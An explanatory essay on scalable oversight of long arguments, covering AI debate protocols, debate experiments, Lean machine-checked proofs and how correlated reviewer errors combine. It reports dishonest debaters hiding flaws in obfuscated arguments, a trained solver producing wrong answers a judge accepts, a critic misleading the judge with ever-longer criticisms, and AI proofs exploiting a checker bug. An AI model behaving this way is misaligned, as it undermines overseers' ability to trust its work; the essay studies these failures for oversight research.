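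The second premise is much harder to meet. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with modest computing power could settle problems far too large to work through directly, but they assumed both debaters had unlimited computing power. A real opponent may choose the wrong branch. If it picks the right one 90% of the time at each of the three levels, it reaches the false claim 73% of the time (0.9³).

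### When neither side can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, using physics problems about icebergs, a ball on a string and the like. They recruited judges online and began screening them after some judged carelessly. Judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so they were attentive but could not simply solve the problems themselves.

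The trials first exposed simpler tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. A dishonest debater could use a vague word early and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. A new rule let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement. If the teammate's answer conflicted with the later meaning, the opponent could show the judge the inconsistency. The same rule could expose a safety report that uses "failure" in two senses.

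Barnes and Christiano could not fix one problem, which they call the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could say where the error was.

One example of this problem is a debate about a very large number. A quick test shows that the number is the product of smaller ones, but finding them is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no factors, and splits this into two subclaims, that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and that it has none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but cannot tell which without finding a factor.

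A general recipe produces arguments like this. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and asserts two things:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the first is false, while the second counts as true in formal logic. The debater can split each half again in a similar way, using a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 basic claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which.

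An opponent who has to guess finds the false claim in the safety report's tree one time in 1,000. The other 999 times, the judge checks a true claim and accepts a false conclusion. The judge can't simply reject any argument that the opponent says contains an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent can say that about a correct argument too. To tell the two cases apart, the judge would have to check a large share of the basic claims, which debate is meant to avoid.

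Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and that these looked no different from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long. Two examples had about 30 statements each with less than half of the argument laid out. For the honest side to win on a basic claim, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

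This evidence consists of examples, with no count of how often judges were fooled, and the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But a few convincing examples are enough to show that the second premise can fail in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support trust in only two kinds of argument: those small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, and those robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws.

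### Writing out every step

One reply is to show the opponent the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the defender writes out every step in a form that a person could judge. The opponent reads all the steps and names one as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The opponent no longer has to guess which unexplored branch contains the flaw.

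Brown-Cohen and his colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to work through the argument, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument, so a judge checking a long legal contract would look at a small, fixed number of sentences.

The method also allows for disagreement among people. Suppose an AI system surveys studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one study as clearly flawed. It must estimate the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 75%. If the opponent disputes this step, the judge asks a group of human raters whether the study is flawed. The defender wins if close to 75% of them say it is.

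In this version, the number of human judgements needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's judgements. A number *K* describes this sensitivity. If the probabilities of the individual judgements shift by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* times that amount. The number of judgements grows with *K*², and even for *K* = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how the number of judgements grows, but not for estimating how many a real review would need.

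Doubly-efficient debate suits the safety report fairly well, because most of the argument is already written down. But the opponent still has to recognise the error when it reads it, and the proof assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. In the tests with planted errors, the best AI reviewer found 81% of them. An opponent with that detection rate would miss a single false claim about one time in five, and the judge would then never see it.

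Other arguments are too long to write out. To show in writing that a program is correct, a programmer would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that the version of an argument a person could judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Experts have the same difficulty when they rely on concepts and instincts that took them years to acquire.

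### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate*, described in the 2025 paper, still follows a short path through the argument but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. The defender, now called the prover, still splits claims into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to estimate the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then has to show where those probabilities are wrong.

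Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next two levels, the error shrinks to 1 point and then to 0.1. A prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw from both sides.

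The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover states whether the main claim is true, and the estimator gives a probability. The prover gets a small reward that is larger on average when the two agree.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
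4. A program draws a set of true and false values from these probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim above. If the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains the difference and the estimator loses it. If the prover predicted the wrong direction, the prover pays.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes.
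6. At the bottom, a human judges a basic claim, and the program compares the verdict with the estimator's probability.

An honest prover can beat a dishonest estimator because the estimator is eventually penalized for lying. If it gives a true claim a low probability, it must either keep giving misleading probabilities down to the last level, where the human verdict exposes them, or switch to accurate ones, which are inconsistent with its earlier answers. The stakes rise at each level so that the prover then gains more than it lost earlier.

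Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. First, a prover who knows the correct answers and has a suitable way of splitting the problem can secure a certain minimum average reward, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any dishonest prover, some estimator keeps the prover's average reward below that minimum without vastly more computation than the prover uses. Therefore, if training brings both sides to their best strategies, the prover will answer almost all questions correctly.

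These guarantees apply to averages over many questions, so an official could not treat one win by the prover as proof that a particular safety report is right. The computation the estimator may need also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, the formula contains a factor of about a billion (2³⁰), so the guarantee is only of practical interest when the prover splits claims into a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its construction uses the true answers, so in practice an AI system would have to learn the strategy through training.

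### How much can depend on one subclaim

The "suitable way of splitting the problem" has to be *stable*, which means that small errors about the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

If the safety conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, any one error overturns it. The ten error probabilities can add up to 10ε, so ρ is 10. If the conclusion needs only six of the ten and all ten are true, it takes five errors to overturn it. Because the error probabilities sum to at most 10ε, the probability of five or more errors occurring together is at most 10ε/5, so ρ is 2.

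This difference greatly affects how many debates training needs. Producing a useful signal takes on the order of ρ*ᵈ* debates, where *d* is the number of levels. For the three-level tree, that is about 8 debates if six of ten subclaims are enough. If the conclusion needs all ten, it is about 1,000, and prover-estimator debate needs no fewer debates than training against an opponent who guesses.

A safety report often depends on every one of its critical claims, so the method may help least where one error does the most damage. The organiser can assume a lower ρ, but an honest prover may then lose even with a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this risk because rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a false one. The estimator's protection against dishonest provers does not depend on stability.

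The 2025 version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision contains the new proof.

### Experiments with debate

Researchers have tested debate on long material mainly with QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), early trials with one or two turns of debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 study found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) then reported gains from training AI debaters against copies of themselves.

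Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained AI models in prover-estimator debate on the same material, but the training did not work. The estimator's probabilities fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed its behaviour, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator answered close to 50% each time even though it had the passage.

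Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training teaches. Their experiment cannot separate that explanation from a simpler one, that the models were too weak. The main runs used a model with one billion parameters, and the largest model had eight billion, far fewer than current leading systems. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments. The result shows that the protocol is hard to train, but it provides little evidence about whether the protocol would stop a capable AI system from hiding a flaw.

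Training worked better in a simpler form of debate on mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve the problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell during training. Adding the critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

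The critic also learned to mislead the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room to explain a real error. This could be a serious problem when a flaw in a safety report depends on several chapters.

Two studies with human judges found modest gains from short debates. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, to 70.1%. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies before and after reading a debate in which each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, but it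 did not improve when people heard a single AI adviser argue for one answer.

A judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still only slightly better than a coin toss. The starting accuracy was low partly by design, since about half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges without giving them such a belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code, logic and mathematics, and found that it beat a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. This also casts doubt on the third premise, because a weak judge may not recognise the error even when the opponent points to it.

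Among these AI experiments, only Guan and Hou's had debaters work down through levels of subclaims. The others mostly tested whether hearing both sides helps a judge answer one fairly short question, so they provide almost no evidence on whether an opponent can find one hidden flaw among 1,000 claims.

### Evidence that does not form a chain of deductions

Even a debate that satisfied all three premises might not suit a safety assessment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) object that debate breaks a claim down deductively, into subclaims that make it true if they are all true. Assessments of advanced AI systems usually combine many experiments, each of which only makes the conclusion more or less likely, and existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine such results when their errors are linked. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote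 both this paper and the original debate proposal.

The stability condition seems to support the opposite conclusion. If two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, errors would have to overturn a quarter of those studies to change the majority, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are. In contrast, a single wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for subclaims that rest on uncertain evidence.

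Stability only partly answers the objection. The theorem assumes that the prover knows the right answer to every subclaim and that a person can settle the basic ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to the safety of the next model. Experts may disagree about that, and splitting the question further may not help. If ten studies rely on the same assumption, an opponent can take the debate straight to it. But the judge then has to decide whether the assumption holds, which may be no easier than judging the original conclusion.

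## Proofs whose parts a machine can check and join

A computer can check every step of an argument that consists only of deductions, so nobody has to search for the disputed step, and approving all the parts does establish the whole. Mathematicians use a *proof assistant*, a program that checks definitions, statements and proofs written in a formal language. The most widely used is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*.

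### How Lean joins the parts

In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks each proof. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from a short, fixed set of logical rules. The author can find the proof by hand, with search tools or with an AI model, because the kernel examines only the finished result. If an AI model invents a step that doesn't follow from the rules, a correct kernel will reject the proof.

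Long proofs consist of many smaller theorems, called lemmas, and authors can use a lemma only as stated. Suppose a lemma states that if backup power starts within 10 seconds, cooling water arrives within 60 seconds. A later proof that relies on it must first show that the power starts within 10 seconds, and can then conclude only that the water arrives within 60. If the later proof requires water within 30 seconds, as chapter 14 of the safety report did, the kernel rejects it. The kernel does not need to recheck the lemma's own proof, because the later proof depends only on the lemma's statement.

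This resembles the lists of what each chapter relies on and provides, but it is stricter. Chapter authors can leave out an assumption they take for granted, but Lean does not accept a proof that is missing an assumption it needs. Lean would also expose the conflict over emergency power, because the author would have to prove that the supply covers the total demand.

### How an unproved part shows up

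In Lean, authors can use a lemma before anyone has proved it by writing `sorry` in place of the proof. This invokes `sorryAx`, an axiom that can prove any statement. An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, which Lean's manual page *Axioms* describes. Users can add others, and a single false one is enough to prove that 2 = 5.

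The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. Suppose theorem C uses lemmas A and B, and nobody has proved B:

| Theorem | Its own proof | Axioms that the command lists |
|---|---|---|
| A | Complete | The three standard axioms |
| B | `sorry` | `sorryAx` |
| C | Complete, using A and B | The three standard axioms and `sorryAx` |

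A reviewer who read only the proof of C would find nothing wrong, because C does follow from A and B. Lean's editor would also show the two blue ticks that mark an accepted proof. According to Lean's reference manual, the ticks appear even when a theorem depends on unfinished proofs, so authors also need to print the axioms the theorem depends on, which shows whether any proof is unfinished. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called `sorry` viral in a 2024 Lean community forum discussion. There is no automatic check for unfinished dependencies in human-checked proofs spread over many papers, such as the classification of finite simple groups.

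Because gaps in a proof are visible, an organiser can divide the work among strangers. According to the Simons Foundation, Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, did this for the prime number theorem, an old result about how prime numbers thin out. A public map showed every statement in the proof and what it depended on. Volunteers proved missing pieces at weekends, and participants in a 2025 workshop finished the rest in five days. Kontorovich did not have to trust any of them, because the kernel checked their work.

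### A proof that nobody read in full

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero. Alpöge published Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, or modules, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Alpöge acknowledged that he did not fully understand some of its methods.

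A day later, the communities that develop Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and the proof in a joint declaration, which Mint (2026) quotes. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. Each check guarded against a different way the proof could have been wrong.

| Check | Who did it | Error it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| All 175,187 modules compile | Sutherland and dozens of Lean users | Incomplete steps, or code that works only on the author's computer |
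| Separate builds produce the same proof file | Dozens of Lean users | A result that depends on one person's machine |
| Several checkers accept the exported proof | Sutherland and the two communities | A bug in any one checker, or source code that tampers with the check |
| The theorems use only the three standard axioms | Sutherland | A hidden gap, or a proof that assumes what it should prove |
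| The five main theorems match reference statements | Sutherland and the two communities | A proof of something weaker under the same name |

The second check comes from TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. The third check matters because Lean source files can run other programs while they compile, which a dishonest author could use to interfere with the result. The checkers therefore worked on an exported copy that contained only the proof and could not run anything.

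Sutherland used three checkers besides Lean's own kernel. The checker nanoda accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche did so in a little over three. The third, lean4lean, initially stopped on five modules because they exceeded its limit on computation steps, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. According to *Гипотеза Римана*, his rerun of the full exported proof through Lean's own kernel was still in progress on 22 November, although the joint declaration already listed that kernel among the checkers used.

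The certificate covers exactly five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function. It does not cover the same conjecture for broader families of functions, so a headline announcing a proof of the "generalised Riemann hypothesis" could overstate what the checkers established.

Human referees could not have reached this level of assurance by dividing up the modules. Even if each module had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a fault that its referee missed, about 17 or 18 faulty modules would get through, and one could be enough to break the proof. A program applies the same rules to every module, so its checking does not become less reliable in this way as the proof gets longer. But an error in the rules or their implementation applies to every module.

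### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two much shorter versions, as Techno-Science (2026) reports. One, written for readability, has about 300,000 lines. The other has about 76,000, not counting comments and blank lines, so the original is more than 200 times as long. Both prove the same results. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks were also favourable.

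Rewriting an ordinary document this heavily would invalidate its earlier approvals. If the operator cut the safety report to a two-hundredth of its length, the forty specialists would have to start their review again. But Rubinstein and Sutherland could check the new version of the Lean proof by rerunning the software.

The short version is still hard to understand, and mathematicians knew that the theorem was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein is writing an account for mathematicians with the help of several AI models. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results.

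### What people still have to judge

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out how easily someone can write a complicated statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it. An author can also redefine the whole numbers or addition, so that a theorem looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but isn't. Similarly, if the operator defined "safe" as "the pressure stays below the limit", the kernel could accept a proof that the plant is safe even though the proof didn't cover flooding.

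The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually favourable case because a trusted formal statement already existed. The hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the formal statement for Mathlib, whose maintainers had checked it. The same project proved a well-known theorem about prime numbers, which is some evidence that its definitions are right. Sutherland also looked at whether the new proof could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which would be difficult if the formal statement were too weak.

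When a machine checks the proofs, people have far less to read. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, when OpenAI released ten AI-generated results in August 2026, it listed twelve formal statements that captured them, so a mathematician could check those statements instead of 249 pages. The reader also needs to check any definitions in the statements that do not come from a trusted library.

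Most theorems have no trusted reference statement. In the discussion that Rute (2025) opened with *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Timothy Chow argued that referees would find it much harder to match a formal theorem to an obscure lemma in a preprint than to a famous conjecture. Formal statements of famous problems can also be wrong. In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan, a member of the Lean community (2026), concluded that a public formal statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, was probably wrong.

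### How often formal statements are wrong

AI models now write many formal statements, and other AI models often check them. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, tested such checkers on 471 statements, mostly formulas for special mathematical functions. Of these, 182 were correct translations and 289 were incorrect, some because the researchers had deliberately altered them.

| Checker | Statements it accepted | Wrong statements among them |
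|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one statement at a time | 178 | 28 (16%) |
| GPT-5.5, sixteen at a time | 203 | 45 (22%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one at a time | 232 | 72 (31%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sixteen at a time | 250 | 88 (35%) |
| Mei and Douglas's combined checks | 105 | 5 (5%) |

Both models accepted more wrong statements when they judged sixteen statements in one call, which is consistent with the decision-load effect that Akinwande and colleagues found. The percentages depend on how many wrong statements the researchers put into the test, and newer models may do better.

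The combined method adds two mechanical checks to the AI judgements. The first evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points to see whether they agree. The second tests for contradictory assumptions, which can prove anything, by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof does not depend on the original conclusion, and the assumptions probably conflict.

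Mei and Douglas added this check after an AI judge approved a formula whose assumptions could not all be true at once. The safety report could have the same problem. A proof that the plant is safe if the backup pump starts within 30 seconds and also takes 90 seconds to start would pass the kernel, but it would not apply to any real plant.

The stricter method also flagged 45% of the correct statements, which creates a lot of extra work for human reviewers. But when experts followed up the flags in existing collections, they found 61 defects among statements labelled correct in a set of 400 graduate-level problems, and another 205 in a set of 617 statements from research projects. The 617 statements had no labels, and Mei and Douglas had assumed they were correct. Some of the defects were in the original mathematical text, not in the translation.

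### When the paper and the code differ

A correct formal statement does not guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave an AI model a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The faulty proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is negative at *x* = 0. The model instead used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted it, although the original written proof was still wrong.

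Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's September 2026 paper on the Navier–Stokes problem with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different method. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI said its models may have found two separate proofs.

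The mismatch does no harm to someone who only needs the final theorem, but the certificate does not cover the paper's version of the lemma, which others may want to reuse. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text, because resolving an ambiguity can require solving an arbitrarily hard problem. People can still compare particular statements with their translations. *Unit* (2026), which describes a proof checker, suggests making such comparisons easier by giving every notion and step in the text its own named counterpart in the code.

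### Whether to trust the checker

The kernel is small enough for experts to examine closely, but it can still have bugs. Rute's discussion lists cases since 2023 in which people got Lean to accept false statements, and some of these did not show up in the list of axioms. One came from a bug in the kernel itself, which the developers have since fixed. In another case, some proofs published with an AI system were invalid because they exploited a bug that silently left steps unproved. Printing the axioms would have revealed the problem.

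For proofs that might be designed to mislead, the Lean manual recommends a tool called Comparator, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. The procedure has four steps:

1. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem's statement in a separate file and lists the permitted axioms.
2. The tool builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, where its code can do no damage.
3. It exports the proof as plain data.
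4. Outside that environment, it runs the exported proof through the kernel and checks that the theorem matches the trusted statement.

Even then, the user has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the tool, the isolated environment and the person who wrote the statement. Independent kernels reduce the risk from programming errors because a bug in one will often make its result differ from another's, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). A flaw in the logic would affect all of them. To address this, the joint declaration on the Riemann hypothesis relied on formal proofs that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, cannot accept an incorrect proof. These formal proofs rest on their own assumptions, but a small checker is far easier to examine than 17 million lines.

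### A collection of checked and unchecked results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, arranged in 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had machine-checked proofs, according to the repository figure reported in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, summarised in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), all three withdrawn papers were among those without Lean proofs.

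If all three papers had been written in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the faulty step. If the author had covered the gap with `sorry`, the two dependent papers would have shown `sorryAx` in their lists of axioms. Because the papers were written in ordinary prose, nothing in the dependent ones showed that they used an unproved result, and a reader had to trace the connection.

OpenAI disclosed that the results were at different stages of verification and that some of the unformalised ones might contain errors. But readers cannot tell from a notice covering the whole collection which results are safe to use. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a machine-checked proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI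 should have released the verified papers first.

The problem gets worse when an argument combines results from the collection. If 42% of the main results have complete machine-checked proofs, the chance that three chosen at random all have them is only about 7% (0.42³). Sutherland expects most of the unformalised proofs to be correct or repairable, but an expert's judgement about a group of papers cannot replace a check of the particular paper someone wants to use.

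### When joining the parts loses nothing

Approving all the parts establishes the whole if five conditions hold:

1. Each part has an exact statement that includes all its assumptions.
2. Other parts use it only as stated.
3. The checker catches every invalid step.
4. Any unproved assumption remains attached to every conclusion that depends on it.
5. People have read the final statement and its definitions and agree that they mean what was intended.

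A correct kernel and the list of axioms take care of the first four. The fifth is manageable because the final statement is usually short.

The safety report meets none of them. Its chapters use "failure" in two senses, and according to chapter 22, cooling water arrives later than chapter 14 requires. Its specialists may catch only 30% of the false claims they read. An estimate labelled provisional in chapter 8 can reappear as established in chapter 30. The official may never have decided exactly what "safe" should mean.

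Rewriting the entire safety report in Lean would not remove the need for specialists. Lean's kernel could check the calculations and the links between chapters, but not whether the starter battery passed its last test. The operator would have to enter that claim as an axiom, along with hundreds of other measurements and expert judgements. The official could use `#print axioms` to list every axiom the safety conclusion depends on, but specialists would still have to check whether each one was true.

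## Combining separate verdicts into one

A specialist's approval of a chapter always leaves some doubt, and the official has to work out how much doubt forty such approvals leave about the whole report. The lead auditor of a corporate group has the same task when combining the work of those who audited its subsidiaries. A complete Lean proof avoids this problem because no doubt carries over from one lemma to the next.

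How to combine verdicts on the parts depends on how the parts support the conclusion. In *conjunctive composition*, the conclusion needs every part to be right, as when the plant is safe only if all forty chapters are sound. In *corroborative composition*, each part separately supports the same conclusion, as when ten studies all find that a shutdown system works. Errors by reviewers and in studies are often *correlated*, meaning they tend to occur together because they share a cause. Compared with independent errors, correlated errors make a conjunctive conclusion more likely to hold and a corroborative one less likely.

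### When every part must be right

Suppose that after review each of the 40 chapters is 98% likely to be free of serious error. If an error in one chapter has no bearing on errors in the others, the chance that all forty are sound is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45.

The official rarely knows whether errors are independent, and without that assumption the verdicts give only a range. Imagine 100 equally likely ways the report could have turned out. Each chapter has a serious error in two of them. At worst, no two chapters go wrong in the same one, so the forty chapters spoil 80 of the 100 and leave 20 in which the whole report is sound. At best, all forty chapters go wrong in the same two, which leaves 98. In general,

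1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₄₀) ≤ P(all sound) ≤ 1 − (the largest *d*),

where each *d* is the chance of a serious error in one chapter. If the left-hand side is negative, the lower limit is zero. Statisticians call these limits *Fréchet bounds*.

If each of forty chapters has a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that the whole report is correct can be anywhere from 20% to 98%. It is about 45% if errors in different chapters are independent. A shared cause of error, such as a faulty database that every chapter draws on, raises it towards 98%. It falls below 45% only if an error in one chapter makes errors elsewhere less likely, which is probably less common. The average number of faulty chapters is 0.8 in every case, but in the 98% case, if any chapter is wrong, all forty are.

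If errors are again independent, each chapter would have to be 99.87% likely to be sound for 95% confidence in the whole report. One approval from a reviewer with a detection rate of 30% raises a chapter's likelihood of being sound only from 97.2% to 98%. Reaching 99.87% would take about eight more approvals of the same chapter, from reviewers who miss errors independently of each other.

### Averages and lowest scores

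Averaging the verdicts hides the added risk from having more chapters, because the average is 98% whether four, forty or four hundred chapters are each judged 98% likely to be sound. It can also hide a chapter that has clearly failed. If 39 chapters are at 98% and one is at 10%, the average is still 96%, although the whole report is at most 10% likely to be sound.

Reporting the lowest verdict would reveal the bad chapter. But when all forty chapters are at 98%, the lowest verdict is also 98%, which is the upper limit of the range and is correct only if all the errors coincide. The weakest-link rule in Ought's film-review experiment had a similar defect because it ignored the number of steps. Both summaries can produce an *overstatement*, a combined assessment with more assurance than the separate verdicts support.

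### When several studies support one claim

Suppose ten studies each conclude that the shutdown system works, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the system does not work, all ten must be misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

But perhaps all ten studies relied on the same test rig behaving like the real plant. If there is a 5% chance that it doesn't, and all ten studies mislead in that case, the chance that they all mislead is at least 5%. That is 500 million times the earlier figure, even though no individual study is less reliable.

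More studies of the same kind barely help. To keep each study's overall chance of misleading at 10%, the chance when the rig is accurate must be about 5.3%, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.1. The chance that *n* studies all mislead is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053ⁿ,

which is 10% for one study, 5.3% for two and 5.0% for ten. The official would gain far more by checking the rig than by commissioning an eleventh study.

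The table shows how correlation affects the two kinds of composition in opposite ways.

| Chance that the conclusion is safe from error | Errors independent | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Forty chapters, all needed | 45% | 98% |
| Ten studies, any one sufficient | 99.99999999% | 90% |

Most long documents contain both kinds of composition. Chapters 11 and 26 of the safety report both confirm that a seal is sound, but they rely on the same test. If each chapter leaves 10% doubt, multiplying the doubts gives 1%, while the real doubt may be close to 10%. The figure for the seal then enters the conjunctive calculation for the whole report. An organiser has to decide which kind of composition applies at each step before doing any arithmetic.

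### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Verdicts from different companies' AI models may not be independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors matched, even when they came from different companies.

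*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models. Its measure works like Cohen's kappa but corrects for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. AI judges in the study also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

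Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1) × φ),

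where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. However many similar judges joined, the number could not rise above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

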